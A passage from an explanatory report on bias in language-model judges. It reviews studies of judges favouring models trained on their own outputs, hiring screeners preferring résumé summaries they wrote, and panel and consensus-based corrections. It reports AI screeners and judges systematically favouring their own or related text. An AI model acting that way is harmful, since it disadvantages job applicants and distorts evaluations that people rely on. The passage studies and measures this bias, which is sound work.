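The researchers then varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data. The table shows Mistral students' average scores on the two benchmarks. The examples include only OpenAI's models, but each test also included the corresponding Gemini models.

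| Relation | Example | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | GPT-4o judges its own student | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, new prompts | GPT-4o judges its student's student | 22.3% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | GPT-4o judges its student's student | 19.3% |
| Same family and series | GPT-4 Turbo judges GPT-4o's student | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | GPT-3.5 Turbo judges GPT-4o's student | 2.8% |

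The preference was almost as strong for a model trained on text from another model that had learned from the judge directly. A developer who trains a model on text from an open model could therefore benefit when GPT-4o is the judge, without knowing that the open model had learned from GPT-4o.

Llama and Gemini also disagreed about their students, with scores of 16.4% for Mistral and 21.9% for Qwen. GPT-4o and Llama barely disagreed (−0.1% and 1.7%). The score measures only how far two judges disagree, so a low score doesn't show that GPT-4o and Llama are fair. If both favoured GPT-4o's student equally, the score would be zero, and replacing GPT-4o with Llama, another company's model, would not remove the bias.

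The judges did little better than guessing when asked to identify their students' answers. But in 82.4% of cases, a small text classifier could tell from an answer which of the three teachers the student had learned from, so the students had picked up recognisable habits. Rewriting the answers to neutralise their style roughly halved the leakage between the GPT and Gemini models, from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was only 5.2% when students learned from a teacher's choices between pairs of answers instead of copying its answers.

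There is some evidence from a real leaderboard that a judge favors models trained on text from related models. AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a GPT-4 judge, ranks three Vicuna models an average of 1.33 places higher than LMArena, which uses human votes. The Vicuna models were trained on text from GPT models. Three models are too few to be sure, and the two leaderboards use different questions. A larger study would be difficult because few developers disclose which models wrote their training data.

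### Choosing between résumés

Employers also use language models to screen job applications, and applicants use them to write résumés. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested whether the screening model favours résumés it wrote.

The experiment used 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were in wide use. For each one, a model read everything except the short summary at the top and wrote a new summary. The screening model then compared the applicant's summary with its own and picked the one it judged stronger.

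After adjusting for features such as length, tone and vocabulary, Xu and colleagues found a self-preference of 82% for GPT-4o, 79% for Llama-3.3-70B and 72% for DeepSeek-V3. Each figure is the gap between two selection rates, so 82% means that GPT-4o would choose its own summary about 91 times in 100 and the applicant's 9 times.

The two summaries described the same person but didn't always contain the same facts. In one published example, GPT-4o's summary mentions a university degree and two languages, and the applicant's own summary mentions neither. A human recruiter might prefer GPT-4o's too. Xu and colleagues therefore ran a second test, in which the models could polish the applicant's summary but not add anything. Their published coefficients imply that self-preference fell to 49% for GPT-4o, 69% for Llama and 64% for DeepSeek, so extra facts don't explain most of the self-preference.

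The models favoured their own summaries much less when the alternative came from another model rather than a person. DeepSeek preferred its own summaries to GPT-4o's by 12% and to Llama's by 15.5%. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own, and Llama showed little preference. Most of the effect may therefore be a preference for machine-written text over human writing.

To estimate the effect on applicants, Xu and colleagues simulated hiring in 24 occupations. In each run, a model chose four of ten summaries for interview. Five people had each written one, and the same model had written another for each of them. Without bias, each group would get two places on average. They report that applicants who used the screening model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than those who wrote their own summaries, with the largest gaps in business occupations such as sales and accounting.

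The meaning of "60% more likely" is unclear here. If it is a ratio, the screener's own summaries took about 2.5 of the four places. If it is a gap between two selection rates, which is how Xu and colleagues use the phrase elsewhere, those summaries took 3.5.

This was a simulation, so it doesn't show how often real applicants lose interviews this way. No employer took part, the screener received only the summaries, and its instructions did not describe the job. The simulation also didn't include summaries by rival models, so we can't tell whether applicants would need the screener's own model or could use any good one.

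### Two ways to reduce the bias

Xu and colleagues tried two corrections. One was to tell the screener to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the résumé. The other was a majority vote among the screener and two small Llama models.

| Screener | No correction | Instruction | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 79% | 30% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% |

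The vote cut the bias by more than half for all three screeners, while the instruction did so only for Llama. But the vote may have worked mainly by adding noise, because the two small models chose almost at random when they judged their own summaries against human ones. If they voted completely at random, they would outvote the screener a quarter of the time. The panel would then choose GPT-4o's summary about 70% of the time, compared with 91% for GPT-4o alone, and the bias would fall from 82% to 41%. Random voting would therefore account for most of the measured reduction. It would also make the panel worse at finding the better résumé. If the screener alone picked the better one 90% of the time, the panel would pick it only 70% of the time.

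### How much a panel of judges helps

A panel of competent judges should do better, and Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of judges from different model families for medical evaluations. Pombal and colleagues tested a majority vote of five large judges, one from each family. On LiveCodeBench, the vote reduced the ratio for GPT-5's code from 20.15 to 4.18 and for Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 1.78 to 1.29. On IFEval, none of the changes was statistically clear.

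GPT-5 can't account for the remaining 4.18 by itself, because it has only one of the five votes. At least two other judges must have accepted the same failed code. When every model failed a criterion, the judges still made the same mistakes more often than chance would predict, and a majority vote can't correct mistakes that most of the judges share.

Pombal and colleagues also conclude that including accurate judges reduces the bias most. But the analysis they cite predicts the average bias of a panel's individual members, not the bias of its joint verdict, and it finds more bias in panels with more accurate members.

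Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far shared mistakes weaken a panel. Nine judges from seven families decided, for example, whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The standard was the majority answer of 100 people. To estimate how many independent votes the panel is worth, Kohli uses this formula:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × φ)

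Nine judges are worth nine independent votes if their errors are uncorrelated. On the main data set, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 independent votes. With the same correlation, no number of judges would be worth more than about 2.6.

| Data set | Nine-judge panel | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% |
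| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% |

If the judges had made independent errors, the panel would have scored about 94% on MNLI. Giving more weight to accurate judges closed at most 11% of the gap, even when Kohli used the correct answers to set the weights. With a panel, nobody needs to know in advance which judge is best. Kohli could identify the best judge only by comparing all of them with the human answers.

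The results concern accuracy rather than self-preference, because these judges weren't comparing their own answers with rivals'. A panel may reduce self-preference more than other errors, because judges from different companies favour different models. In the invented leaderboard, Alder's and Birch's biases cancelled out.

### Pulling judges towards a consensus

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, a paper presented at the conference AAAI, use a panel's consensus to correct its individual judges. Their method builds on Elo ratings, which come from chess. Each judge compares pairs of answers, and each comparison changes the ratings of the two models that wrote them:

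new rating = old rating + *K* × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the expected result depends on the gap between the two ratings, and *K* controls the size of the change. Ordinary Elo uses the same *K* for every comparison. The researchers trained a small neural network to choose *K* for each comparison and make the result less extreme than 1 or 0, based partly on how closely each answer resembles the judge's own. The network can therefore give less weight to a verdict that favours an answer similar to the judge's. Its training used no human labels and pulled each judge's ratings towards the average of all ten judges.

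On 100 new prompts, the judges' ratings differed 63.4% less after the correction, and their average correlation with human ratings rose from 0.65 to 0.81. But the simple average of the ten judges' uncorrected ratings had a correlation of 0.89 with human ratings. Someone who has already run all ten judges would therefore do better to average their ratings. The method is more useful for someone who can run only one judge after the network has been trained.

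Agreement among judges is by itself a poor sign that a correction has worked. When the researchers removed the information about the judge's own answer, the judges agreed even more closely, but their correlation with human ratings fell to 0.51, lower than with no correction.

### When the consensus is wrong

Consensus helps when judges err in different directions. In an invented example, three judges score a wordy answer that deserves 70 points, and a correction moves each score halfway towards the average of the three. The table shows each judge's error in points.

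| Case | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite errors, before | +9 | −9 | 0 | 18 |
| Opposite errors, after | +4.5 | −4.5 | 0 | 9 |
| Shared error, before | +9 | +9 | 0 | 18 |
| Shared error, after | +7.5 | +7.5 | +3 | 18 |

When A and B err in opposite directions, the correction halves the total error and doesn't change the score from C, the accurate judge. If A and B both overrate wordy answers, the average is 6 points too high. C's score is then the furthest from the average, so the correction moves it the most, and in the wrong direction, while the total error stays the same. If the correction moved all three scores all the way to the average, each judge would give the wordy answer 76 points and rank it above a concise answer that deserves 74, even though C had ranked the two correctly before the correction.

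Zhang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may reinforce a bias that most judges share and may make a very accurate judge slightly worse. They also prove that the total error never increases in a simplified version of the method, but as the example shows, the judge that is right can still become less accurate.

In Kohli's results, a majority sometimes overruled a better judge. On SNLI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 84.2% and the panel scored 77.7%, so Claude was right and the majority was wrong on at least 65 of the 1,000 questions. Nobody could have told from the votes alone which of them was right.
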